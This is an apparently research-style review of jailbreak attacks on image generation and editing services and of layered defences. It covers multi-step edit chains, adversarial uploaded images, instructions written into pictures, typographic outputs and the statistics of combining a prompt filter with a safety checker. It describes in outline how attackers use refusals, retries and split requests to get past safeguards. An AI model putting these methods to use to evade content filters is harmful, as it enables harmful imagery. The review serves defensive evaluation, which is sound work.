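A user can also reach a harmful picture through a series of edits. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing*, started with 150 requests that each of four image services had refused. They turned these into 1,070 two-step sequences, ran them by hand on the services' public websites, and asked three people to judge the results. The share of sequences that succeeded ranged from 27.6% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 62.3% on GPT-4o. In a sample of 50 requests, each tried with several sequences, the share of requests that succeeded ranged from 60% to 86%.

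Most of the sequences produced offensive slogans and only 19.3% used only pictures, so the study is mainly evidence about lettering. Results for the sequences that changed pictorial elements ranged from 11% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 72% on GPT-4o.

*Chain-of-Jailbreak* has no fair comparison with single requests, because Wang and colleagues kept only the single requests that had failed. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) has a better comparison. They wrote 781 descriptions of harmful target pictures and turned each into a text request, a single edit and a four-turn sequence that generates a picture and then edits it three times. In the single edits, the picture and the instruction each looked harmless alone. The table gives the share of outputs that a panel of three AI models judged harmful. Each request had only one attempt, so these rates are not comparable with the ASR-4 figures above.

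| Model | Text request | Single edit | Four turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% | 53.9% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 17.4% |

Editing was somewhat riskier than text-to-image generation for the two commercial systems, but with 781 requests per column, a gap of less than 4 or 5 points could be chance. Gemini's rise of 7.6 points from text to a single edit is therefore fairly solid, while GPT-5's rise of 2.6 points is doubtful. There is no clear evidence that four turns are worse than one edit.

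The open models, Qwen-Image and OmniGen2, show the reverse pattern. They generate pictures whether or not the request is safe, so caution is unlikely to be the reason. More likely, they fail to follow tasks that take several steps. If so, commercial models may become easier to lead to a harmful result as they follow edits more faithfully, unless their filters improve at the same rate.

In both studies, the final picture is itself harmful. Splitting the request weakens a filter that examines each instruction separately, but a safety checker can still examine the whole final picture. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) describes a worse case for the defender, in which a set of pictures conveys a hateful message that no single picture contains. The prompt filter and the safety checker can then classify every item correctly and still let the message through.

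Wang and colleagues tried a defence that checks the outcome of the whole conversation. They prompted each model to describe the picture and decide whether it was safe before making it. On 40 sequences that had got past all four services, this stopped 97% on average, while asking only for the description stopped 26%. The difference suggests that most of the blocking came from the explicit safety decision, although some of those sequences might have failed on a second run anyway. Wang and colleagues report no false alarm rate.

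### Checking the edited region and comparing before with after

If content outside the edited region can change the safety checker's result, a service could check the edited region separately. In 2022, Rando and colleagues suggested checking parts of generated pictures. This should be easier with inpainting because the edited region is already known. In the invented example, the separate check would give 0.26 with either background and block both pictures.

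A knife that looks harmless in a crop of a kitchen table may not look harmless in the whole picture, so the service would need to check both and would have the false alarms of both checks. If each check blocked 2% of harmless edits, the two together would block between 2% and 4%. Editing by instruction often has no marked region, so the service would first have to work out what had changed. The separate check of the crop might also be less effective against MMA-Diffusion, whose alterations affect the redrawn region too.

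No published work appears to have tested whether checking only the edited region stops U3-Attack or any similar attack. Region detectors such as NudeNet are fairly close to this idea, but Yan and colleagues did not include one among their checkers.

Comparing the picture before and after the edit could show that a clothed person has become an unclothed one, or that the edit added a bikini. In a long series of edits, the service would need to compare the result with the first upload, since each edit may change little. The service still could not tell from the comparison whether the person had agreed.

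*UniSAFE* tested parts of this approach by using a panel of three models to assess each request together with its output. For an edit, the request includes the original picture. The panel's average scores had a correlation of 0.962 with those of three human raters. That is encouraging, but Lee and colleagues used the panel to score a benchmark after the fact. A live filter has to be fast and cheap to run, and its false alarm rate matters far more because most of the edits it receives are harmless.

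*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) tests whether a checker can distinguish pictures that differ only in their harmful part, a skill that a filter for image edits would need. It uses an image editor to make a safe version of each of 128 unsafe pictures. A checker that relies on the general look of a scene would probably give both versions the same verdict. However, the checker judges each picture separately, so the test doesn't measure how well a filter could judge the change if it received both.

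Other defences examine the request before the edit is made. *When the Editing Intent Is Split* (2026) adds a step to an open editing model that reconstructs the whole intended edit from the text and the pictures, then judges it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a similar check in a commercial product, which analyses the uploaded picture and the prompt together to find malicious edits. The product then checks the output as well. The published results cover the system as a whole and don't give separate figures for edits or for the joint check.

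## What happens when the input image carries the request and the words are harmless?

Some attacks pair a harmless prompt with an uploaded picture that contains the harmful request. A text-only prompt filter can't detect the request, so the safety checker has to stop the attack on its own. The request can be hidden in a change to the picture that is too small for people to notice but still alters what the generator produces. It can also be visible, as words or marks drawn on the picture.

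### How two filters become one

The attacker's words are the same as an innocent user's, so the prompt filter blocks them only as often as it blocks harmless prompts by mistake. If the filter blocks a share f of harmless prompts, and the safety checker misses a share m of the pictures that the attack produces, the share of attempts that pass both is (1 − f) × m. With f at 2% and m at 20%, 19.6% of attempts succeed, compared with 20% if the safety checker were used alone. Making the prompt filter strict enough to refuse 10% of harmless requests lowers the success rate only to 18%.

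Good prompt filters stop many attacks that work through wording, which gives attackers a reason to move the request into the image. In *AdvI2I*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested four filters on five sets of attack prompts. Without a filter, the prompts succeeded 48% to 100% of the time. A language model used as a filter cut this to 2% to 20%. A word list stopped one set completely but had no effect on another, from which the attackers had removed the obvious words. The comparison doesn't show how many harmless prompts each filter would have refused, so the stricter filters may look better than they are.

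Shi and colleagues measured perplexity, one of the signs that such filters use. An earlier attack that swaps words in the prompt raised average perplexity from about 857 to 2,070. Their own attack, Mirage, leaves the prompt unchanged, so a perplexity filter would detect nothing unusual.

### Hidden changes to the uploaded picture

A generator that accepts pictures first turns the upload into numbers with an image encoder, often a version of CLIP. A small change to the pixels can change those numbers a lot, so an upload that still looks like a painting or a shirt to a person can guide the generator much as an explicit picture would. In these later attacks the altered picture supplies the harmful content, which came from the wording in MMA-Diffusion.

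*AdvI2I*, which first appeared in 2024, was an early example. Zeng and colleagues tested it on 200 pairs of images and harmless prompts, using NudeNet to detect nudity. On InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits images from written instructions, the attack succeeded in 81.5% of cases without a safety checker and 18.0% with Stable Diffusion's checker. On an inpainting model, the checker cut the rate from 82.5% to 10.5%. Zeng and colleagues then used white-box access to the checker to build a second version, which succeeded in 70.5% and 72.0% of cases on the two models with the checker in place. The checker was therefore a strong defence only against the version that wasn't designed to evade it.

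The checker also cut the success rate for violent content on InstructPix2Pix from 80.0% to 32.5%, although its concept list covers only sexual content. The test pictures came from a collection of suggestive photographs, so the checker may have reacted to the bodies in them rather than the violence. It may not protect as well against a violent edit of a street scene.

The person who uploads an altered picture may not know that it was altered. *Mind the Trojan Horse* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2025) describes an attacker who posts altered pictures online and waits for other people to use them. One test used altered pictures of clothes that a shopper might try on virtually. Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 83.3% of the resulting images, compared with 5.4% when the clothing pictures were unaltered. A service with that checker would have blocked most of the explicit images, but it would also have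 refused shoppers who did nothing wrong and who might blame the service.

Any filter can block a bad result, but it can't produce the one the user wanted. Chen and colleagues had more success with an image encoder they had retrained to resist small changes. It kept the altered picture's embedding closer to the original's, so the user was more likely to get the result they wanted. But the retraining also shifted the encoder's output for ordinary pictures, which made the generator follow them less faithfully.

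### Mirage and the choice of safety checker

Chen and colleagues' attack was not designed to get past a safety checker. When Shi and colleagues reran it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it succeeded in 4% of cases against the built-in CLIP checker, 0.5% against a vision-transformer (ViT) classifier and 2% against NudeNet. Mirage, published in October 2026, is also designed to get past the checker. It alters the uploaded image so that its embedding moves towards the harmful target and away from concepts that checkers commonly block, then uses the service's refusals to adjust the image further.

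The target can be a written description or a reference picture. Shi and colleagues used 100 descriptions and 200 pictures, and allowed up to 20 queries for each. The table gives the share that succeeded against each checker.

| Generator | Target | CLIP checker | ViT checker | NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Text | 84% | 80% | 84% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Image | 79.5% | 18% | 43% |
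| SDXL | Text | 96% | 94% | 75% |
| SDXL | Image | 98% | 28% | 97% |
| Kandinsky 2.2 | Text | 51% | 63% | 64% |
| Kandinsky 2.2 | Image | 64% | 81.5% | 82% |

For image targets on Stable Diffusion 1.5, replacing the built-in checker with the ViT classifier cut the attack's success rate from 79.5% to 18%. With 200 cases, that gap is too large to be due to chance. The ViT classifier also did much better than the other checkers on SDXL. It had no such advantage with text targets, probably because a sentence allows a wider range of pictures than a reference image does, and some of those pictures will pass the checker.

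On Kandinsky 2.2 the advantage disappears even for image targets. Every attempt got past every checker, usually on the first query, and the only failures were pictures that didn't resemble the target closely enough. Either the attack works unusually well on Kandinsky, or many of its pictures were too mild to block. The results don't show which, because Shi and colleagues didn't have a person or a harm classifier judge the pictures. They counted an attempt as a success if the picture passed the checker and its CLIP similarity to the target exceeded a set value. Either way, an operator who chooses a checker from tests on one generator can't assume that the ranking will hold on another.

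The attack assumes less access than MMA-Diffusion, but it still relies on some knowledge of the target. Shi and colleagues took the concepts to avoid from the list that Rando and colleagues had recovered from Stable Diffusion's checker, so an attacker facing the CLIP checker knew its concepts and lacked only the thresholds. They also built the attack on a public CLIP encoder of the same type that Chen and colleagues list for common versions of the add-on that lets these generators accept pictures. A commercial service with a private encoder would probably be harder to attack, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that finding a good substitute for one is difficult.

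They tested each checker separately and put no prompt filter in the pipeline. For image targets on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the success rate against all three checkers together should be at most about 18%, because a picture must pass the ViT classifier to pass all three. It could be far lower if the few pictures that pass the ViT classifier tend to fail the others.

### How much repeated attempts matter

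Shi and colleagues also ran Mirage on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without the repeated queries.

| Target | Queries | CLIP checker | ViT checker | NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | One | 58% | 38% | 34% |
| Text | Up to 20 | 84% | 80% | 84% |
| Image | One | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Image | Up to 20 | 79.5% | 18% | 43% |

With one query, all three checkers stopped at least 92.5% of the attempts with image targets, even Stable Diffusion's, the weakest of the three here. Most of Mirage's success with image targets therefore depends on the attacker submitting a picture, learning whether the service blocked the result, and trying again.

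Repetition alone could explain much of the gain that Shi and colleagues credit to adjusting the picture after each refusal. The same upload can fail once and succeed later because the starting noise changes. If each attempt against the CLIP checker had an independent 7.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.925²⁰, or about 79%, which is almost exactly the observed rate. The same calculation gives 10% for the ViT classifier and 26% for NudeNet, below the observed 18% and 43%, but those estimates rest on one and three successes, respectively, in 200 attempts.

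Some targets are surely harder than others, so plain repetition would be less effective than this calculation suggests, and the adjustments probably help. Resubmitting the same picture unchanged would show how much they help, but Shi and colleagues did not run that test.

Both explanations lead to much the same advice for a defender. Mirage relies only on whether the service delivers a picture, which the service can't hide even if it hides its checker's scores. The service can, however, limit how often a user retries after a refusal. Successful attacks with image targets took 8 to 9 queries on average. Under the simple calculation, a limit of three attempts would cut the success rate against the CLIP checker from 79% to about 21%. An attacker could get around the limit by using several accounts, at some cost.

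### Requests drawn or written on the picture

Newer editing models can follow an instruction that the user marks on the picture, for example with an arrow and a few words. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual*, first released in February 2026, tests what happens when the text field is empty and the uploaded picture carries a harmful instruction that anyone looking at it could read.

*When the Prompt Becomes Visual* introduces IESBench, a benchmark of 1,054 marked pictures in 15 categories of harm, and uses it to test four commercial systems and three open models. The paper's "attack success rate" is a bypass rate. A stricter measure, the high-risk ratio, counts only valid edits that the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, rates 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of harm. On the full benchmark, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 had a bypass rate of 70.3% and a high-risk ratio of 52.0%, while Google's Nano Banana Pro had rates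 of 80.9% and 70.6%. The open models had no safeguards to bypass, and their high-risk ratios ranged from 70.6% to 90.3%.

These rates alone don't show whether moving the request into the picture helped the attacker, so the study also made a fifth of the benchmark's requests in words.

| System | Bypass rate: words | Bypass rate: picture | High-risk ratio: words | High-risk ratio: picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
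| GPT Image 1.5 | 46.8% | 71.7% | 42.0% | 54.1% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 48.8% | 84.4% | 44.9% | 71.2% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 88.8% | 96.1% | 72.2% | 71.7% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 93.2% | 93.7% | 86.3% | 84.9% |

GPT Image 1.5 blocked 53% of the written requests but only 28% of the same requests when they were put in pictures, a drop of roughly half. Nano Banana Pro's block rate fell from 51% to 16%, a drop of roughly two thirds. The remaining refusals could come from a check on the upload, a check on the result or the model itself, but these can't be distinguished by testing the systems from outside. Qwen-Image-Edit and Seedream 4.5 blocked few of the requests even when they were written.

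Harmful results rose less than bypasses did. On GPT Image 1.5, harmful results rose by 12 points, but with about 205 requests in each column, the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22 points. Some requests got past the safeguards and then failed because the model misread the markings. In a small check on seven pictures, changing how the markings looked also changed the results considerably for every system except Nano Banana Pro. The exact rates therefore depend on how the test pictures were drawn, but the large increases in bypass rate for the two better-protected systems are unlikely to be an accident.

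How much a safety checker can help depends on the category of request. GPT Image 1.5 let through 38.9% of the requests for sexual or non-consensual intimate pictures and 48.9% of those for violent scenes, but 94.0% of the requests to tamper with commercial documents and 97.2% of those for false medical pictures. In the last two categories, the marked picture gets past the prompt filter, and a checker that examines only the finished picture has no visible sign of harm to detect. A forged expiry date, for example, looks like any other expiry date. Nano Banana Pro fits the pattern less neatly, since it let through 84.2% of the sexual requests and only 41.3% of those to remove or falsify copyright marks.

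Gemini 3 Pro is a reasonable judge on the evidence given. On a 5% sample of the edited pictures, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.79, the highest of five models. It put 75.0% of the sample in the high-risk group, compared with 75.1% for the human raters. Nano Banana Pro is a Gemini 3 image model, so a judge from another company would have been a better choice for that system.

The study also proposes a defence in which the model reviews the picture and text together before editing, and states in words whether the result would be safe. This turns the visual request back into language, where safety training is usually stronger. Added to the open version of Qwen-Image-Edit, the review cut the bypass rate from 100% to 66.9% and the high-risk ratio from 90.3% to 61.7%, while adding about 2% to the running time. It had similar effects on two other open models. The review is useful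 given how little time it adds, but the attack still worked most of the time.

A separate test mixed harmful and harmless markings and is harder to interpret. The review reportedly detected 75% of the attacks there, although it had blocked only a third in the main test. The test also gives an AUC of 75.7%, where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%. If the review gives only a yes or no answer, these figures imply that it flagged about 24% of the harmless requests, which is too many for an editing service to refuse. A better vision-language model might make fewer mistakes, and operators can also screen the upload separately.

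Requests in images can range from clearly visible to hidden. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) reports that writing in an input picture affected the output of GPT-4 and Dreamina, an image service, even when the writing was too faint to notice. An attacker can also split a request between the text and the picture. *When the Editing Intent Is Split* compares split requests with matched versions that use only words or only a picture, and includes harmless controls in its tests of defences.

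### When the harmful words are in the output

TYPO, an attack from July 2026, resembles these cases, but it uses no input image and puts the harmful content in the output image. The attacker disguises a harmful request in the prompt and asks for a document-like image, such as a poster or manual, in which the generator writes out the harmful text. The prompt still contains a harmful request for the filter to detect, although the wording conceals it. The safety checker has the harder task because it must detect harm in the image's text, while most checkers look for harm in what an image depicts.

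In *TYPO*, Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial systems: GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro, Qwen-Image-2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite. They took harmful requests from two standard collections, and the whole-number success percentages suggest they used 100 from each. GPT-5 scored the results from 0 to 5 for severity and usefulness to a wrongdoer, and a score of at least 4 counted as success. They report that GPT-5 agreed with a manual review more than 95% of the time. The TYPO attack succeeded in 91% to 97% of cases, while the undisguised requests never succeeded on GPT-Image-2 and succeeded 9% to 34% of the time on the other systems.

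The type of output seems to matter even when the request isn't disguised. In a preliminary test, Xie and colleagues gave a Gemini model 400 harmful requests twice, asking once for a written answer and once for an image containing the answer. The model complied more often when asked for an image, by 43.8 percentage points on average. *Reading Between the Pixels* (April 2026) had already distinguished pictures that depict harm from pictures that contain harmful writing, although Xie and colleagues present the weakness as previously unreported.

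Xie and colleagues propose no defence of their own, but they tested five existing ones against TYPO on GPT-Image-2. A word list let through 95% of the attacks and a perplexity filter 96%. On the image side, a CLIP-based filter let through 95%, and Q16 let through 78% while flagging 7% of harmless images. The fifth defence extracts text from the generated image and passes it to Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe text. It let through 9% of the attacks when the text had a standard layout, but 81% with the most effective of four unusual layouts, which people could still read. A safety checker that reads text can therefore block most of these attacks, but only when its text extractor can recognise the writing.

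## How much should a second filter add, in theory?

Suppose a prompt filter misses 10% of harmful attempts and a safety checker also misses 10%. The share that gets past both is 1%, the product of the two rates, only if the attempts that get past the prompt filter are no more likely than others to get past the safety checker. Most of the theory comes from engineers who ran into the same problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make critical software safer by running several versions of a program side by side. Their work deals with accidental failures, so it needs some adjustment for attackers, who choose their requests and try again after a refusal.

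### The joint miss rate

Let x be everything a user submits in one attempt to get a harmful picture, including the words and any uploaded picture. Let a(x) be the chance that the prompt filter misses x, and b(x) the chance that the safety checker misses the resulting picture. For a fixed prompt, a(x) is usually 0 or 1, while b(x) can lie anywhere in between because the picture changes with the starting noise.

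For a given attempt x, the chance that both filters miss is a(x) × b(x), provided that any randomness left in their two decisions is independent. This condition always holds when the prompt filter's answer to that attempt is fixed. The joint miss rate, written E[ab], is the average of that product over all the harmful attempts a service receives.

The covariance of a and b measures whether they tend to be high on the same attempts. Its definition is Cov(a, b) = E[(a − E[a])(b − E[b])], which multiplies out to E[ab] − E[a]E[b]. Rearranging gives

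P(both miss) = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b).

The first term is the product of the two miss rates. The covariance raises the combined miss rate above that product if the filters tend to miss the same attempts, and lowers it if they tend to miss different ones. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) give the same formula for pairs of computer programs in their survey *Modelling software design diversity*.

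Suppose a prompt filter and a safety checker each miss 10% of attempts. If the covariance between their misses is zero, the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%, and the safety checker stops nine tenths of what gets past the prompt filter. If the covariance is 0.04, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, or 5%, and the safety checker stops only half.

A covariance of 0.04 looks small, but the largest possible value for these two filters is 0.09. The table shows the range.

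| How the misses overlap | Covariance | Joint miss rate | Share of the prompt filter's misses that the checker stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt beats both | −0.01 | 0% | 100% |
| Independent | 0 | 1% | 90% |
| Half the misses coincide | 0.04 | 5% | 50% |
| All the misses coincide | 0.09 | 10% | 0% |

From the separate miss rates, an operator can therefore conclude only that the joint miss rate is between 0% and 10%. To narrow that range, the operator has to run the same attempts through both filters and count how many get past both.

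The covariance can also be close to zero when the prompt filter adds almost nothing. This happens when the uploaded picture contains the request, because a(x) is then close to 1 for every attempt.

### Independent work, dependent failures

Hardware engineers often multiply failure rates, because separate parts mostly wear out at unrelated times. Software instead fails when an input exposes a design mistake, and identical copies all contain the same mistake. The proposed remedy was to have separate teams write the same program and decide each output by a vote among the versions. Proponents hoped that the programs would fail independently if the teams never spoke to one another.

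Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written by separate teams do not necessarily fail independently. They imagined a large population of programmers and defined the difficulty of each input as the share of them who would write a program that fails on it. Difficulty varies between inputs. If one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so a second program is more likely than usual to fail on it too, even if the programmers worked in isolation. For two programs from the same population, the joint failure rate equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the difficulty. The two fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

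They illustrated this with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails, and under another each has a 0.6 chance. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But the chance of two tails is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, not 0.25, even though neither coin affects the other.

The effect can be much larger with filters. Suppose 80% of harmful attempts are so blunt that both filters always catch them, and the other 20% are subtle enough that each filter misses them half the time. Each filter then misses 10% of all attempts. If the filters fail independently on any given subtle attempt, both miss a quarter of the subtle attempts, which is 5% of all attempts. The covariance is therefore 0.04, even though the filters share no component.

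Eckhardt and Lee had no field data on how difficulty varies across inputs, so they made up a distribution they considered reasonable. In it, any one program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Taking a majority vote of five versions cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100, but it would have cut it by a factor of more than 100,000 if the versions failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 versions, when 5 would have been enough if failures were independent.

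Either filter in an image pipeline can block a picture alone, without a vote. For two programs, either of which can prevent the failure, the same distribution gives a joint failure rate of about 6 in a million, compared with 4 in 100 million if they failed independently. The second program cuts failures by a factor of about 34, which is a large gain but far less than the factor of almost 5,000 expected under independence.

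Littlewood and colleagues give a smaller example in which every program handles the most common input correctly and failures cluster on four rare inputs. A program picked at random fails 0.58% of the time, and two programs fail together 0.37% of the time, so the second prevents only about a third of the first one's failures. Multiplying their failure rates, which assumes independence, would predict joint failure only 0.00336% of the time. They chose the figures to make the effect obvious, so the example doesn't show how large the error usually is.

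Experiments suggest that real programs fall somewhere in between. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three versions that decided by majority vote were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single versions. In another experiment, a backup version prevented about 70% of the failures that the main version would have had alone.

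Some of Knight and Leveson's groups of three, however, were less reliable than some of the single versions. A favourable average over many combinations doesn't guarantee that any particular one is good. When either filter can block on its own, adding the second can't raise the miss rate, but it might lower it very little. An operator therefore needs a measurement of the particular pair it runs.

### Why two filters miss the same attempts

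Software versions fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone. Filters share that problem, and a few others besides.

One reason both filters may miss the same attack is that they share an encoder. If the prompt filter and the safety checker are both built on CLIP, a subject that CLIP represents badly may get past both. But MMA-Diffusion's altered pictures transferred poorly between CLIP-based checkers, which suggests that a shared encoder doesn't make joint misses certain.

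Training data can have the same effect without a shared encoder. Two classifiers may both have been trained on thousands of examples of nudity and very few of gore, or only on English captions, or only on photographs. Each will do worst where its examples were scarce, which may well be in the same places for both. A developer who uses one classifier's outputs to label the training data for another also passes on the first one's mistakes.

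The definition of harm may matter even more. If an operator writes one policy and builds both filters from it, any subject the policy leaves out gets past both. Suppose 5% of harmful attempts concern such a subject, and each filter independently misses about 5% of the rest. Each filter then misses about 10% of all harmful attempts, and a little over 5% get past both. Almost all of those concern the omitted subject, so adding it to either filter would reduce them much more than enforcing the existing policy more accurately.

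Users also vary in skill, and a skilled user may be harder to stop at both stages than a careless one. Pooling their attempts then produces a positive covariance even if the two filters are unrelated for each type of user. The covariance therefore depends on the mix of attempts as well as on the filters. Littlewood and colleagues make the equivalent point about software, which can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another who gives it different inputs. A joint miss rate measured on blunt requests from a public collection may greatly understate the rate for a service that attracts determined attackers.

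### When the covariance can be negative

Eckhardt and Lee's model always gives a covariance of zero or more, because both programs come from the same population and the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989) changed that assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* by letting teams use different methods, so that an input might be hard for one method and easy for the other. The variance in the earlier formula then becomes a covariance, which can be negative, so in principle two programs can fail together less often than if they failed independently.

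A prompt filter and a safety checker have a better chance of this than two programs written to the same specification, because they examine different things. In this invented example, half of the harmful attempts are of one kind and half are of another.

| Kind of attempt | Prompt filter misses | Safety checker misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent words, explicit picture | 18% | 2% | 0.36% |
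| Revealing words, ordinary-looking picture | 2% | 18% | 0.36% |
| All attempts | 10% | 10% | 0.36% |

Each filter is strong where the other is weak, so the covariance is −0.0064 and the joint miss rate is about a third of the 1% expected if the filters were independent.

In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) apply the software models to deliberate attacks. They argue that each layer should be especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. Just keeping two defences separate can at best make their failures independent, and even that is unlikely, because both respond to the same input.

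It is hard to know in advance whether a pair of defences will behave this way. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's experimental data and a negative one in data from another experiment. That second experiment was rather contrived, with deliberately planted errors, so it isn't safe to assume a negative covariance without measuring it.

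The value of a second filter depends on its own miss rate as well as how much its misses differ from the first filter's. Suppose the first filter misses 10% of attacks. If a second filter misses 8%, including half of those the first one misses, 5% evade both. If it instead misses 20% but catches nine tenths of what the first one misses, only 1% evade both, so the filter that is weaker on its own is the better addition. But a very different filter can still be the worse choice if its own miss rate is high enough.

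### Attackers choose which attempts to make

The formula averages over all the attempts a service receives, but an attacker wants one that works. In the example with 80% blunt and 20% subtle attempts, the average joint miss rate is 5%, but an attacker who has learned which requests count as subtle succeeds 25% of the time. The gap is wider still if each filter always gives the same answer to the same input, because an attempt that gets past both once will do so every time, and other people can copy it.

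The average reflects how common such attempts are but doesn't show how hard they are to find. A guarantee against a deliberate attacker would have to limit the largest value of a(x) × b(x), and no one can test every possible x. The negative covariance in the last table gives little assurance against such an attacker. Both kinds of attempt in the table happen to have the same joint miss rate, but an attacker could try a third kind, with innocent words and an ordinary-looking picture. A forged medical scan is a plausible example.

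Littlewood and Strigini argue that probabilities apply to deliberate attacks because both sides face uncertainty. The attacker doesn't know the system fully, and the owner doesn't know what the attacker will do. Some security specialists reject probabilities altogether because attacks are deliberate. Littlewood and Strigini do accept that attacks differ from accidental failures in one important way. Once someone discovers a hole, others may exploit it heavily until the owner fixes it. Averages can therefore help an operator estimate how long a pipeline will last before its first serious failure, but they are a poor guide to the days after a working attack appears on a forum.

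*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tests whether several weak defences can be combined into a strong one. The defences are meant to protect image classifiers from small pixel changes that make them mislabel a picture. Researchers had proposed many such defences by 2017, but most were weak. The paper studies three combinations on standard sets of small images showing handwritten digits and everyday objects, and gives the attacker full knowledge of the classifier and the defences.

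The first combination compares the classifier's answers for the original picture and simplified versions of it, and treats disagreement as a warning. The second uses a general classifier alongside specialists that each know only some of the categories. The designers intended the parts of each combination to make up for one another's weaknesses. Attacks by He and colleagues defeated both combinations on every image they tried, using changes they describe as small.

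The third combination joined three detectors from unrelated research groups and rejected a picture if any one of them flagged it. Of the three combinations, this is the closest to an image pipeline, where either filter can block. Without a detector, the attack needed an average distortion (the total change to the pixels) of 0.11. With all three detectors, it needed 0.18, about 60% more but still too small to see.

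To find out why the combination added so little, He and colleagues altered pictures to fool one detector at a time, then tested them on the other two. The table names each detector after its first author.

| Pictures built to fool | Also fooled Gong | Also fooled Metzen | Also fooled Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | – |

Pictures built against either of the first two detectors nearly always fooled Feinman's as well, so it added almost nothing against them. Pictures built against Feinman's fooled the others only about a fifth of the time. The overlap between two filters therefore depends on which one the attacker starts with, and a single figure for the pair may not show this. The difference may simply mean that Feinman's detector was the easiest to fool.

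He and colleagues conclude that combining weak defences doesn't make a strong one. Their evidence supports this for the combinations they tested, against an attacker who knows exactly how the defences work. Whether the finding extends to a prompt filter and a safety checker is less clear. All three detectors looked for the same kind of tampering in the same picture, whereas a prompt filter examines text and a safety checker examines images, and a hosted service can keep the internals of both hidden. Adding a second defence also had some effect in the study, since the attacker had to change the picture more.

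Later work was somewhat more hopeful. *ATHENA* (2020) reports that weak defences can complement one another if there are many of them and they differ enough. But most image pipelines have only two or three, and according to the paper, a set that small is unlikely to work against every kind of attack.

### What repeated tries do to a small miss rate

If each try has an independent chance p of beating both filters, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for the joint miss rates from the examples above.

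| Joint miss rate | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | Average tries until the first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36% | 0.36% | 3.5% | 30% | 278 |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100 |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | 20 |

Even if two filters are fully independent, a joint miss rate of 1% means that at least one of 100 tries will probably get past both. At 5%, this is almost certain. The same arithmetic applies to a service that returns several pictures per request, except that pictures from one prompt are not fully independent tries because they have much in common.

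The last column may be the most useful to a defender. In *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016) measure security by the number of attempts an attacker needs. They study an electric motor that exchanges encrypted messages with its controller over three channels, and ask how many keys an attacker must try before gaining control of two. Using a different key for each channel can raise that number substantially, though it can't make up for badly flawed encryption. They measure effort because an attacker may give up or move to an easier target. For an image service, an increase from 20 tries to 100 could make a casual user stop, and it also gives the operator 80 more refusals in which to notice the account.

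The formula assumes that tries are independent, which often isn't true. In the example with blunt and subtle attempts, the joint miss rate is 5%. An attacker who will accept any harmful picture and draws a new request each time has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. The chance is only 20% if the attacker wants one particular picture and keeps rewording the request, assuming a blunt request stays blunt however it is reworded. The attacker then never succeeds for 80% of target pictures and is practically certain to succeed for the other 20%. Because the success rate on the first try is 5% in both cases, studies need to report the share of targets for which any try succeeded as well as the share of tries that succeeded.

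### Why separate feedback helps the attacker

Suppose each filter independently lets through one attempt in ten. If the service gives the same refusal whichever filter blocked the attempt, the attacker has to beat both at once by chance, which happens once in 100 attempts on average.

An attacker who can tell which filter refused, and can keep what worked against one while changing what the other examines, can beat the filters one at a time. Finding wording that passes the prompt filter takes about 10 tries. Keeping that wording and finding a picture that passes the safety checker takes about 10 more, for a total of about 20. The difference between beating filters one at a time and all at once grows quickly with more filters. Three such filters would take about 30 tries one at a time but 1,000 all at once.

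Each new filter multiplies the attacker's work unless the attacker gets separate feedback from each filter, in which case it only adds to the work. For two independent filters that each miss 10% of attempts, separate feedback reduces the expected number of tries from 100 to about 20. A covariance of 0.04 between the filters' misses would cause the same reduction without separate feedback.

Splitting the attack into one part for each filter works only if the parts don't interfere. Rewording the prompt to pass the prompt filter also changes the generated image, which may make the safety checker easier or harder to pass. The attacker has more freedom in image editing, as in MMA-Diffusion, because they can change the prompt and the uploaded image separately.

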